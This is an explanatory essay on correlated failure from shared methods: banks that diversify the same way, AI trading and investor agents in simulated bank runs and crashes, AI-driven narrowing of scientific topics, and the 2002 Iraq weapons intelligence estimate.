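When banks share a flawed method, the harm can reach people who have never dealt with any of them, because a wave of bank failures damages the whole economy. The harm from a flawed hiring algorithm shared by employers is narrower and falls mainly on applicants. Economists were studying the danger of banks sharing flawed methods before language models existed.

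### How spreading risk makes banks alike

A bank usually makes itself safer by spreading its money across different kinds of loans. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, they tend to fail together, as the economist Wolf Wagner argued in 2010 and Beale and colleagues in 2011.

Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of loans, to farms and to shipping companies. In any year, each kind has an 8% chance of losing a tenth of its value and a 2% chance of losing half, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 8% of its assets. If one bank lends only to farms and the other only to shipping companies, each fails 10% of the time. If both banks split their money equally between the two kinds of loans, and one kind loses a tenth of its value, each bank loses 5% of its assets and survives. They fail only if both kinds lose a tenth or either loses half.

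| | Each bank's chance of failing | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank specialises | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| Both banks split equally | 4.6% | 0% | 4.6% |

Splitting cuts each bank's risk of failure by more than half, but makes a double failure 4.6 times as likely. The case for keeping the banks different is weaker here than in the earlier farming example, because similar banks fail less often on average, whereas planting a single variety left the average loss unchanged. In the banking example, society is better off with specialised banks only if a double failure does more than five times as much damage as a single one.

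When a bank fails, its rivals can take over its customers, unless they have failed too. Goodhart and Wagner (2012) argue in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* that governments cannot risk letting many banks fail at once. This gives bankers a reason to take the same risks as their rivals, because a bank that fails alongside others is more likely to be bailed out. Managers who lose money when everyone else does are also less likely to lose their jobs.

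Shared trading rules can do similar damage. Before the 1987 stock market crash, many large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares when prices fall. During the crash, their sales lowered prices further, which led to more sales. In August 2007, one hedge fund's sales reduced the value of similar holdings at other funds, which then sold too. Goodhart and Wagner think regulators make such episodes more likely when they encourage every bank to adopt the same "best practice" for managing risk.

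Goodhart and Wagner propose requiring a bank to have more capital, meaning its owners' money available to absorb losses, if its profits or share price move closely with those of other banks. Each bank could then find its own cheapest way to be different. They do not want regulators to tell banks what to invest in, because banks can resemble one another in too many ways for a rule to cover. Correlations rise in every crisis, so they would rank banks against one another instead of using the raw figures, to keep requirements from jumping at the worst moment.

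This scheme might not work well for AI. If every bank adopted the same model, the banks would become more alike, but their ranking might hardly change and the average requirement would stay the same. A shared weakness also shows up in profits and share prices only once it affects them. The fault in CrowdStrike's software did no harm for months before it crashed computers, and a flaw in a popular credit-scoring model could stay hidden for longer.

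### What regulators know about AI in finance

In a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list five sources of such risk. Two of them, a lack of substitutes for a critical service and common exposure to the same risk, bear directly on shared AI. The researchers compare common exposure to a biological system that lacks diversity. They rank the difficulty of monitoring AI first among the features that could make these risks worse, followed by the small number of suppliers and the use of similar models. They describe this list of features as speculative and incomplete.

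Cecchetti and colleagues have only patchy figures on how much financial firms use AI. In a survey of 85 EU banks in spring 2023, most were neither using AI nor planning to do so soon, and very few used language models. They warn that this survey is out of date. By 2024, half of the insurers in another survey used AI in non-life business, such as car insurance, and 24% used it in life insurance. Asset managers mostly used AI to support human decisions. The few funds that advertised their use of AI performed no better or worse than others.

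About 20% of EU businesses of all kinds used AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). American surveys found more use in finance than in manufacturing, but the surveys differ too much in their questions and definitions for direct comparison. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a European Central Bank (ECB) study dated 18 November 2026, says that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI to score borrowers, detect fraud and manage investments, and that they could face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. An outage at a shared supplier would stop all these tasks at once, but an error might not affect them all, because a model that misjudges small businesses as borrowers may still be good at spotting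 stolen cards.

The ECB's language on suppliers has become firmer. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote that risks may increase if AI tools spread widely and come from a few suppliers. The foreword to the ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* described "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" as already adding to the risks that companies and public authorities face.

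Kohli (2026) reports in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* that one supplier accounted for 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, and that three accounted for 88% of what businesses spent on access to AI models. But these figures cover users and businesses in general, and don't show whether financial firms use the same supplier for the same important decisions. A bank and an insurer might both be customers of the largest supplier, but the bank might use it to draft emails and the insurer to price policies.

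Nobody appears to have traced a real loss at a bank or fund to shared AI yet. The usual precedents are the episodes of 1987 and 2007 and the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). All three predate today's language models. Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate reliance on a single supplier with the CrowdStrike outage, which was not an AI failure. Kohli writes that data on trades by AI agents "do not yet exist at scale", so for now the best evidence comes from simulations.

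### Algorithms that panic together

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, put AI investors into a simplified version of a bank run. A fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them must choose between cashing in their share now for a certain payment of 1 and staying for a later return. Each payment of 1 forces the fund to sell assets worth 1.25, because it has to sell in a hurry. If W investors leave, each of those who stay receives

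2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ measures the strength of the fund's investments, which ranges from 0.4 to 1 in the experiment. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 when nobody leaves, but only 0.79 when the other 29 all leave. An investor should therefore do what the others will do, so a panic can be self-fulfilling. Whatever the others do, leaving is better when θ is below 0.5 and staying is better when it is above about three-quarters.

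Some of the investors were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. Each one keeps an estimate of the payoff from staying and another of the payoff from leaving. After every round, it replaces the estimate for the action it took with 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the latest payoff. Anand and colleagues trained the algorithms for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The algorithms coordinated very well, all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

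Anand and colleagues then introduced a risk of default. Staying in the fund now paid out with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing, with the same average payoff as before. This should have made no difference to investors who care only about averages, but the algorithms left in nearly every case, even when the fund was strong.

The cause is the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. Suppose θ is 0.8 and an algorithm correctly estimates that staying pays 1.6 on average when nobody leaves. Five defaults in a row would reduce its estimate to 0.94. Leaving pays 1 for certain, so the algorithm would start to leave. It would then learn about staying only when it tried it at random, which happens less often as training goes on. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about one in 3,000, but there are half a million rounds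 in which it can happen. Hedden and Raghavan raised the same worry about people who all abandon the better of two options after an unlucky start.

The other investors were 30 copies of one language model, DeepSeek's R1, with identical instructions. The risk of default hardly affected their choices, because they worked out the average payoff instead of learning from losses. But when either outcome was possible, only part of the group left, because some copies assumed that the others would stay, some that the others would leave, and some that each was equally likely to do either.

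Anand and colleagues regard this unpredictability as a risk in itself, but the disagreement could also help to prevent a full-scale run. When θ is 0.6, investors who stay earn more than those who leave, as long as fewer than 20 others leave. Relying on this would be unwise, though, because the copies disagreed only due to tiny numerical differences between runs of the model. They became much more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength. They then all reasoned that investors would leave if their reading was below a certain level, and acted accordingly.

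The number of suppliers would have predicted these results poorly. Thirty algorithms made the same mistake even though each learned separately, while 30 copies of one model did not all act alike. The algorithms shared a learning method and a history of defaults. The main experiment did not mix the two types of investor or use language models from several companies, so it can't show whether a varied group would have been more stable.

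### Shared opinions and shared selling rules

Kohli simulated a market in which AI agents manage people's savings, and separated two things that investors might share: their opinions about stocks and their rules for selling. The market has 20 large American stocks, with price movements sampled from real ones between 1990 and 2022. Each agent's opinions about the stocks depend partly on its supplier. As automatic safeguards, half of the agents reduce their clients' holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them when the client has lost more than 15%. The agents are simple programs, not language models, but Kohli made their opinions correlate about as much as those of real models.

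At today's level of concentration among chatbot suppliers, the average correlation between any two agents' opinions is about 0.49. By the formula for effective votes, the opinions of millions of clients' agents are then equivalent to those of about two independent investors. Even with countless suppliers of equal size, this would rise only to 3.5 investors, because the opinions of models from different suppliers are also correlated.

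Kohli measured the danger by how far the agents' own trading lowered the market over five days, using the fall exceeded in only the worst 1% of cases. When agents controlled 5% of the market, this fall was 1.41%. The table shows how various changes affected it.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten suppliers of equal size | None measurable |
| Large random variations in each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
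| Selling spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on agents' total trading when it becomes heavy | 35% smaller |
| Different settings for each agent's safeguards | 52% smaller |
| The previous three changes together | 63% smaller |

More suppliers did not help because opinions about stocks mostly move money from one stock to another. An agent that dislikes an airline sells it and buys something else, which can cause crowding in particular stocks but has little effect on the market as a whole. The safeguards, however, sell everything at once, and they all react to the same price movements. As with the corn hybrids of 1970, there was variety, but not in the part that caused the failure. Giving the safeguards different settings, which is also a form of diversity, was the most effective single change in the table.

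Using varied suppliers did limit the damage when one of them was faulty. Kohli made one supplier's agents too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when 80% of agents used that supplier, and by 0.19% when 10% did. When the same error affected every supplier, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, however many suppliers there were. If each supplier is equally likely to have such a fault, a market with ten suppliers would have ten falls of 0.19% for every fall of about 1.2% in a market with one. Diversity would again make losses smaller but more frequent.

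Kohli also replayed real crises with agents added. Agents controlling 10% of the market deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three changes combined. They made the 2008 crash slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back before the market bottomed. The danger is therefore greatest in sudden crashes. In a separate test on 240 simulated markets, the concentration of suppliers did not help predict the worst falls in each market. An index based on the agents' total trading and its effect on prices explained more than half of the variation in those falls.

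The sharp distinction between opinions and selling rules arises partly because the simulation lets an agent's supplier influence its opinions but not its selling rule. A language model that managed someone's savings might also decide when to sell everything, and clients of the same supplier could then have the same selling rule. Supplier diversity might matter much more in that case. The simulation also leaves out bonds and professional traders, who could soften a fall by buying or make it worse by selling ahead of the agents.

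### What the remedies would cost

Sharing a model could increase the money a bank needs to set aside against its AI agents' mistakes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates that a bank would need $2,245 for a single agent. In a group of 256 agents with independent errors, smaller losses from some agents offset larger losses from others, so the bank would need only $153 per agent, or about $39,000 in total. If all 256 use the same underlying model, it would need $782 per agent, or about $200,000 in total.

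A second supplier would help only partly, because the errors of two companies' models are not independent. In the trading experiments in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, strong models from different companies were more closely correlated than weak models from the same company. Kim's team found a similar pattern with exam questions. A second supplier would still protect a bank against a fault at one of them, though the bank would have to pay for both.

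Another option is an exit plan for moving a bank's work elsewhere if a supplier fails. This spares the bank from running two systems all the time. The plan is useful only if the bank can move quickly, but in the survey covered by heise online, most companies expected changing providers to take at least six months. A plan that looks sound for one bank may also be impossible for all of them to carry out at once. By Kohli's figures, the largest business supplier receives 40% of spending. If it shut down and all its customers moved to the other suppliers, those suppliers would have to handle about two-thirds more work, possibly within days.

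Only someone who can see many banks' plans could notice that they rely on the same suppliers. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* describes new powers that may help. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets requirements for how financial firms manage the risks of outside technology suppliers, and UK regulators can directly oversee suppliers whose failure could disrupt several financial institutions.

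Limits on automatic trading look cheapest in Kohli's simulation, which found no measurable cost to clients from the three changes combined. But the estimates are imprecise. Under different assumptions, they ranged from a loss of about 1 percentage point a year to a gain of 2.7, and none was clearly different from zero. An average can also hide losses for particular clients. A client whose agent sells over five days may stay invested through more of a crash than one whose agent sells at once, which is what that client chose the safeguard to avoid. When agents have different settings, two clients with the same needs may also sell at different times, for reasons unrelated to either of them.

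The cap on trading works better alongside the other changes. On its own, the strictest version reduced the worst falls by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days. A looser cap combined with slower selling and varied settings took effect on only 0.7% of days. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast. A pause would give people time to override the algorithms' selling but would not correct what the algorithms had learned, so they might continue to sell when trading resumed.

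## AI tools and the range of methods in science

Scientists can share a mistake for decades. In the mid-20th century, most researchers who studied peptic ulcers came to believe that stomach acid caused them, and work on the rival theory that bacteria were responsible nearly stopped. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, trace this partly to a single influential study in 1954 that seemed to rule bacteria out. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial theory, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published the evidence that eventually settled the matter in its favour.

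Some researchers worry that AI will make such mistakes more common, by drawing scientists towards the same questions, methods and ideas.

### How scientists settle on the worse method

Zollman (2007) used a computer model to study how a scientific community can go wrong in this way. The scientists in the model choose between two methods. Method A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Method B is slightly better and succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε, but the scientists know only that the probability is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. In each round, they each use the method they think is better n times and share the results with the colleagues they are in touch with. If B succeeds k times out of n, Bayes' rule for updating beliefs multiplies the odds that B is better by

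((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2k − n)

Zollman set ε, B's advantage over A, at 0.001. Suppose each scientist who tests B runs 1,000 trials per round (n = 1,000). B then succeeds 501 times per round on average, but in about 46% of rounds it succeeds fewer than 500 times, which counts as evidence against it. A scientist who is 55% confident in B and sees 470 successes drops to 49% and switches to A. If ten scientists all see one another's results, this one unlucky batch can make everyone who only slightly preferred B switch to A. If they form a ring in which each hears from two neighbours, only three people see the batch. The others may continue to test B, and their results can persuade those who switched to return to it.

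A community that abandons method B learns nothing more about it. The same was true of the algorithms that stopped choosing a sound investment fund after a few losses. Zollman found that communities with more links between scientists agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse method.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model again with many other settings. The ring was more reliable than the fully connected community only if there were few scientists, they collected little data at a time and the two methods were almost equally good. If B succeeds 55% of the time instead of 50.1%, a batch of 1,000 trials points the wrong way only about once in 1,500 rounds. Having fewer links then just slows everyone down. The benefit is also largest where a mistake matters least, since a scientist who wrongly prefers A loses one success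 in a thousand. (That could still be a lot of patients if the method is a common medical treatment.)

There are ways to preserve rival methods other than keeping scientists uninformed. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups solve problems, including people's reluctance to change their habits, work by maintaining several solutions for a while. But the diversity has to end at some point. In a later version of Zollman's model, communities whose members were very stubborn and had few links to one another could stay divided forever.

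### What scientists study when they use AI

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warned that AI could lead to scientific monocultures. Scientists might come to prefer questions and methods that suit AI, and mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all the plausible ones. Messeri and Crockett also feared that scientists would treat AI as a neutral observer and see less need for colleagues with different points of view.

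Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for signs of narrowing in 41.3 million papers. The updated version that *Nature* accepted covers 1980 to 2025 and six natural sciences, from biology to geology. They trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It scored 0.875 out of 1 on a sample labelled by experts, using a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period predates chatbots, and the common methods included older tools for finding patterns in data, such as neural networks that analyse images.

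Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Early-career scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues mapped papers as points in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and calculated how widely samples of papers were spread. Samples of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. AI research was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which partly supports Messeri and Crockett's prediction.

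Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI use caused the individual advantages. The advantages persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but scientists who write more papers are more likely to use AI in at least one of them. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 5 papers would have a 4% chance of at least one AI paper, and a scientist with 50 would have a 31% chance. The study's career data count someone as an AI user after a single AI paper, so AI users would publish more on average in those data even if AI did nothing for them.

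AI papers may also cover a narrower range of topics because they share a technique. Papers that share any one technique, such as electron microscopy, probably cover fewer topics than papers that use all the others. AI papers narrow science as a whole only if they replace more varied work, and comparing them with non-AI papers cannot show whether they do.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found a similar concentration in 227 million works from 46 fields. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics was about 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI. Journals also retracted AI papers more often in many fields. In dentistry, which had the smallest clear gap among the health sciences, they retracted 0.92 per 1,000 AI papers and 0.44 per 1,000 others. But between a third and a half of AI papers also used linear models,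 a standard family of statistical methods, compared with about a quarter of papers that used only non-AI methods. Researchers have so far often used AI alongside older methods, so the range of methods may have narrowed less than the range of topics.

Individual AI papers can still be original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared over a million papers on measures that combined novelty with citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth on these measures. Papers that applied existing AI tools mostly made unusual combinations of existing knowledge, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new terms. This is compatible with Hao's findings, because papers can each be unusual compared with earlier work and still resemble one another.

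### Similar ideas from different models

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the same effect in short stories. Some writers received story ideas from a language model. Readers judged their stories more creative and better written, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with, but these stories were also more alike than those of writers who worked alone.

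Using several models may not solve this problem, because different models can give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means virtually identical. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

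Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common. They measured the similarity of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical score of about 0.7. The averages for different models are therefore not far above the score for different ideas. Some excess similarity remained, since 61% of answer pairs in one of Jiang's tests scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of Schaeffer's pairs with different ideas.

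Fifteen newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also mostly used one metaphor, comparing time to a river in 80.5% of their answers. People have used this metaphor since ancient Greece, so it is unclear whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of them.

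They also found that a different prompt could make answers more varied. When they told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

Metaphors may be a poor guide to science. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested scientific ideas more directly. The study gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent papers and asked for hypotheses, and 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses based on their own papers. Models that answer straight away mostly proposed similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed a wider range, though the test could not show whether it was wider than the scientists' own. The wider range is encouraging because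 more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes on exam questions. Agreement on questions with one right answer evidently doesn't reliably predict how varied models' suggestions will be.

All the models, including the reasoning models, proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect or relationship, less often than scientists did. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because scientists seldom publish null results, so models rarely see them in training. Choosing models from different companies would not help much, since they all learn from the same published literature.

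Scientists may narrow the range further when they choose among AI's suggestions. The scientists in the study were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated these ideas as less novel.

Bao and colleagues also modelled what happens when many studies use AI and acquire a common bias. Each study's result is then

true effect + shared bias + the study's own error

If the studies' own errors are independent, they average out as studies accumulate, but the shared bias does not. Suppose each study's own error is typically 10 units, and AI lets researchers run four times as many studies but adds a shared bias of 2 units. The table shows the typical error in the average of all the studies.

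| Field | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| New field (4 studies, or 16 with AI) | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Mature field (100 studies, or 400 with AI) | 1.0 | 2.1 |

AI makes the new field more accurate because that field has too few studies. The mature field had little to gain from more studies, and with AI it ends up twice as far from the truth. Bao's simulations also favour using less AI in mature fields. But the model assumes that AI adds a shared bias, so its results are not evidence that AI does.

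Bao's analysis of 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences found that the share of abstracts with no null findings had been falling but rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The range of topics in medicine first grew and then shrank. The timing suggests that language models were a cause, but the models may have changed how scientists word abstracts more than what they find, and the end of the pandemic also changed what medical researchers studied.

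### Teams of different AI researchers

Singer and Garzino Demo think these worries are best answered by building teams of AI systems that reason differently from one another, instead of a single superintelligent system. They expect diverse teams to search more widely and to keep considering unpopular hypotheses for longer. Some members could also be cautious and others bold, a mix that is hard to achieve in a single researcher or model.

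Part of their case rests on a theorem by Hong and Page (2004) about problem solvers who each search in their own way and work as a relay, each starting from the best solution found so far. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that none always finds the best one alone, and that wherever one gets stuck short of the best solution, another can improve on it. Under these conditions and some technical ones, a large enough group chosen at random can beat an equally large group of the best individuals.

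Suppose a problem has three dead ends. The best solver gets stuck only at the first, from 20% of starting points. Two weaker solvers each get stuck from 40% of starting points, one only at the second dead end and the other only at the third. A team of copies of the best solver still fails from 20% of starting points, but the two weaker solvers together never fail, because whenever one is stuck, the other can move on.

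In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem was trivial and that, as stated, it needed a further condition to be true. The proof chooses the best individuals from a pool so large that they are all copies of one solver. It also makes the random group so large that it almost certainly includes every kind of solver. By assumption, somebody in that group can always improve on an imperfect solution, so the group is bound to win. Hong and Page had also run simulations in which random groups beat the best individuals, but Thompson credited the random groups' success to randomness, not diversity. Thompson also objected to people citing the theorem as mathematical proof that diversity is good for real organisations.

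Daniel Singer, who later co-wrote *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain the simulated groups' success. This answers Thompson's point about the simulations, but the proof is still simple and its conclusion follows largely from its assumptions. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) then tested other kinds of problems in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Hong and Page had used random problems, so doing well on one did little to predict doing well on the next. With less random problems, expertise carries over and a group of the best performers can beat a diverse group. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, similarly found that diversity helped simulated scientists only if their problems were hard enough.

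The theorem is therefore best read as a list of conditions under which diversity helps, and two of them are doubtful for teams of AI researchers. One is that at least one team member can always make progress where the others are stuck. Singer and Garzino Demo recognise that a model asked to criticise its own work will probably have the same blind spots as when it produced that work. They suggest varying the randomness of models' answers, giving models different roles and, above all, using models with different training data and designs. But models from different companies still share some blind spots. For example, 67 models all failed on the same 17 mathematics problems.

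The other doubtful condition is that everyone can tell which of two solutions is better. People often can in mathematics and programming, by checking a proof or running a program, but much less often with scientific hypotheses. When Bao and colleagues had AI systems rate hypotheses, no system's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. Even conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. A diverse team might therefore come up with the right hypothesis and then discard it. A model that Bao's team trained on scientists' ratings did better, picking the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time. But a team that relied on it would inherit the scientists' preferences.

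Singer and Garzino Demo also argue that AI teams avoid many of the drawbacks of diversity among people, such as personal friction and years spent on competing approaches. That is plausible for work done entirely on computers. But a team testing five theories of a disease still needs laboratories and patients for all five, however quickly it came up with the theories.

### Slower agreement or lasting error

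In Zollman's model, more reliable agreement takes longer, and Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that slow agreement also does harm. Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year. A closely connected field takes two years to adopt it but wrongly rejects it 10% of the time. A loosely connected field takes five years but wrongly rejects it 4% of the time. If a wrong rejection lasts 30 years, the average loss is 4,800 lives in the closely connected field and 6,000 in the loosely connected one. The loosely connected field loses fewer lives only if a wrong rejection lasts more than 50 years.

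In this example, correcting mistakes sooner helps more than making fewer of them. The closely connected field would lose 2,800 lives on average if it reconsidered rejected treatments after 10 years, and 3,120 if it instead reduced wrong rejections to 4% without becoming any slower. Larger experiments would also help and, like faster correction, they would not require scientists to know less about one another's work. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the advantage of having fewer links disappears when scientists collect more data at a time.

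The objection that diversity leads to duplicated work is less clear-cut, because scientists who all follow the same trend also duplicate one another's work. Hao and colleagues think this is happening in AI research, where many papers build on the same popular work without citing one another. They acknowledge that some of this overlap is useful because it lets scientists check results. But scientists who repeat a study with the same model and data may also repeat its mistakes.

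Scientists have little reason to fix this themselves if AI brings them more papers, citations and promotions. Seed companies likewise had little reason to stop using the Texas cytoplasm. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute, in its summary of Hao's study, recommends rewarding research in areas with little data and supporting the collection of new data. Funders could also pay a few groups to keep testing methods that most of their field has abandoned. Most of those methods would probably prove worse, so funders would have to accept many failures for an occasional discovery like the cause of ulcers.

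## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate and forecasts made with AI

Governments can also check one group's conclusions against another's. On important questions, US intelligence agencies pool their views in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint report that also records dissents. The estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded Iraq the following March, and investigators then found no significant stocks of these weapons and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. The WMD Commission (2005), a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons.

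### Shared assumptions and a shared source

After the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought, and they did not want to be fooled again. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, the analysts started from the reasonable assumption that Saddam Hussein was still hiding weapons, but came to hold it so firmly that hardly any evidence could count against it. When several informants said that Iraq had no banned weapons, intelligence officers dismissed their reports as disinformation. In twelve years, the agencies produced no analysis of the possibility that Saddam had destroyed the weapons.

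The agencies also relied on the same informant, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and refused to let the Americans do so. It passed the story to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent other agencies almost 100 reports based on it between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA's collectors thought analysts were responsible for judging whether the source was credible. Analysts found the story detailed and technically plausible, but nobody had established that Curveball was in a position to know, and it turned out to be invented.

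Three other informants seemed to confirm Curveball's account of mobile laboratories, with one report each. One of them later retracted the claim. The DIA had labelled another a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn the report, so the estimate still used it. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the laboratories took, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone viewing the images.

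Curveball's story also affected judgements about chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that specialists in these weapons had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports changed their minds. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too.

Many foreign agencies also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, but their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed because they shared reports and even analyses, often without revealing the source. One informant could therefore look like several. The question was also hard, and Eckhardt and Lee gave difficulty as the reason separately written programs fail together. Probably only six or seven senior Iraqis knew that Saddam had halted the programmes, and Iraq's generals were surprised to learn in late 2002 that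 there were no such weapons. Another agency with the same kind of information would probably have made the same mistake.

### The dispute over the aluminium tubes

The agencies disagreed about one central piece of evidence. In early 2001, they learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought these were for centrifuges, machines that spin at high speed to enrich uranium for a bomb. The Department of Energy, home to the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for rockets. It considered the tubes too narrow and their walls too thick for a good centrifuge. Iraq also wanted enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, far more than any country in its position had ever run. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket Iraq already made.

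The CIA became more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges because the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the recognised authority on conventional weapons, advised that they were a poor choice for rockets. The center's analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, even though the Energy Department had reported them in August 2001. In 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA declined, on the grounds that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

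The table shows where the agencies stood in the October estimate.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | Yes, mainly because of the tubes |
| National Security Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | No | Yes, because of other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | No | No |

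Brookings' *Technical difficulties* calls the Energy Department the only consistent bright spot in the affair. The department was right about the tubes because it had its own experts and data. The agencies that intercept communications and study satellite images were just as separate from the CIA, but accepted the CIA's view.

### Why the dissents changed so little

The Energy Department weakened its dissent about the tubes by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, and on reports that Iraq wanted uranium from Niger, which turned out to be based on forged documents. The other agencies gave the Niger reports little weight, and the CIA and DIA would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes. The estimate counted all of them among the "most agencies" that held this view, which hid how little they agreed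 on the reasons for it. An Energy Department analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

That left the State Department's bureau as the only one to reject the conclusion. The Air Force dissented on whether Iraq's drones were meant to spread biological agents. None of these objections challenged Curveball's story.

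The procedure gave no extra weight to expertise, and one senior official complained that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department. The agencies also had little time for argument. Senators asked for the estimate in September, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks, after a single all-day meeting. The commission thinks more time would not have changed the main judgements. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) adds that the organisers did not consult a panel of outside experts. A senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", although the International Atomic Energy Agency shared the Energy Department's doubts about the tubes.

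Some CIA weapons analysts said that managers rewarded work that agreed with the consensus. In a 2004 survey, 17% of analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views. Across the whole CIA, 23% of analysts said the same, so the problem was not limited to Iraq.

Neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. But the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that officials making the case for war downplayed the dissents about the tubes. Better procedures within the agencies could not have stopped officials from doing this.

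### Assigned critics and real dissenters

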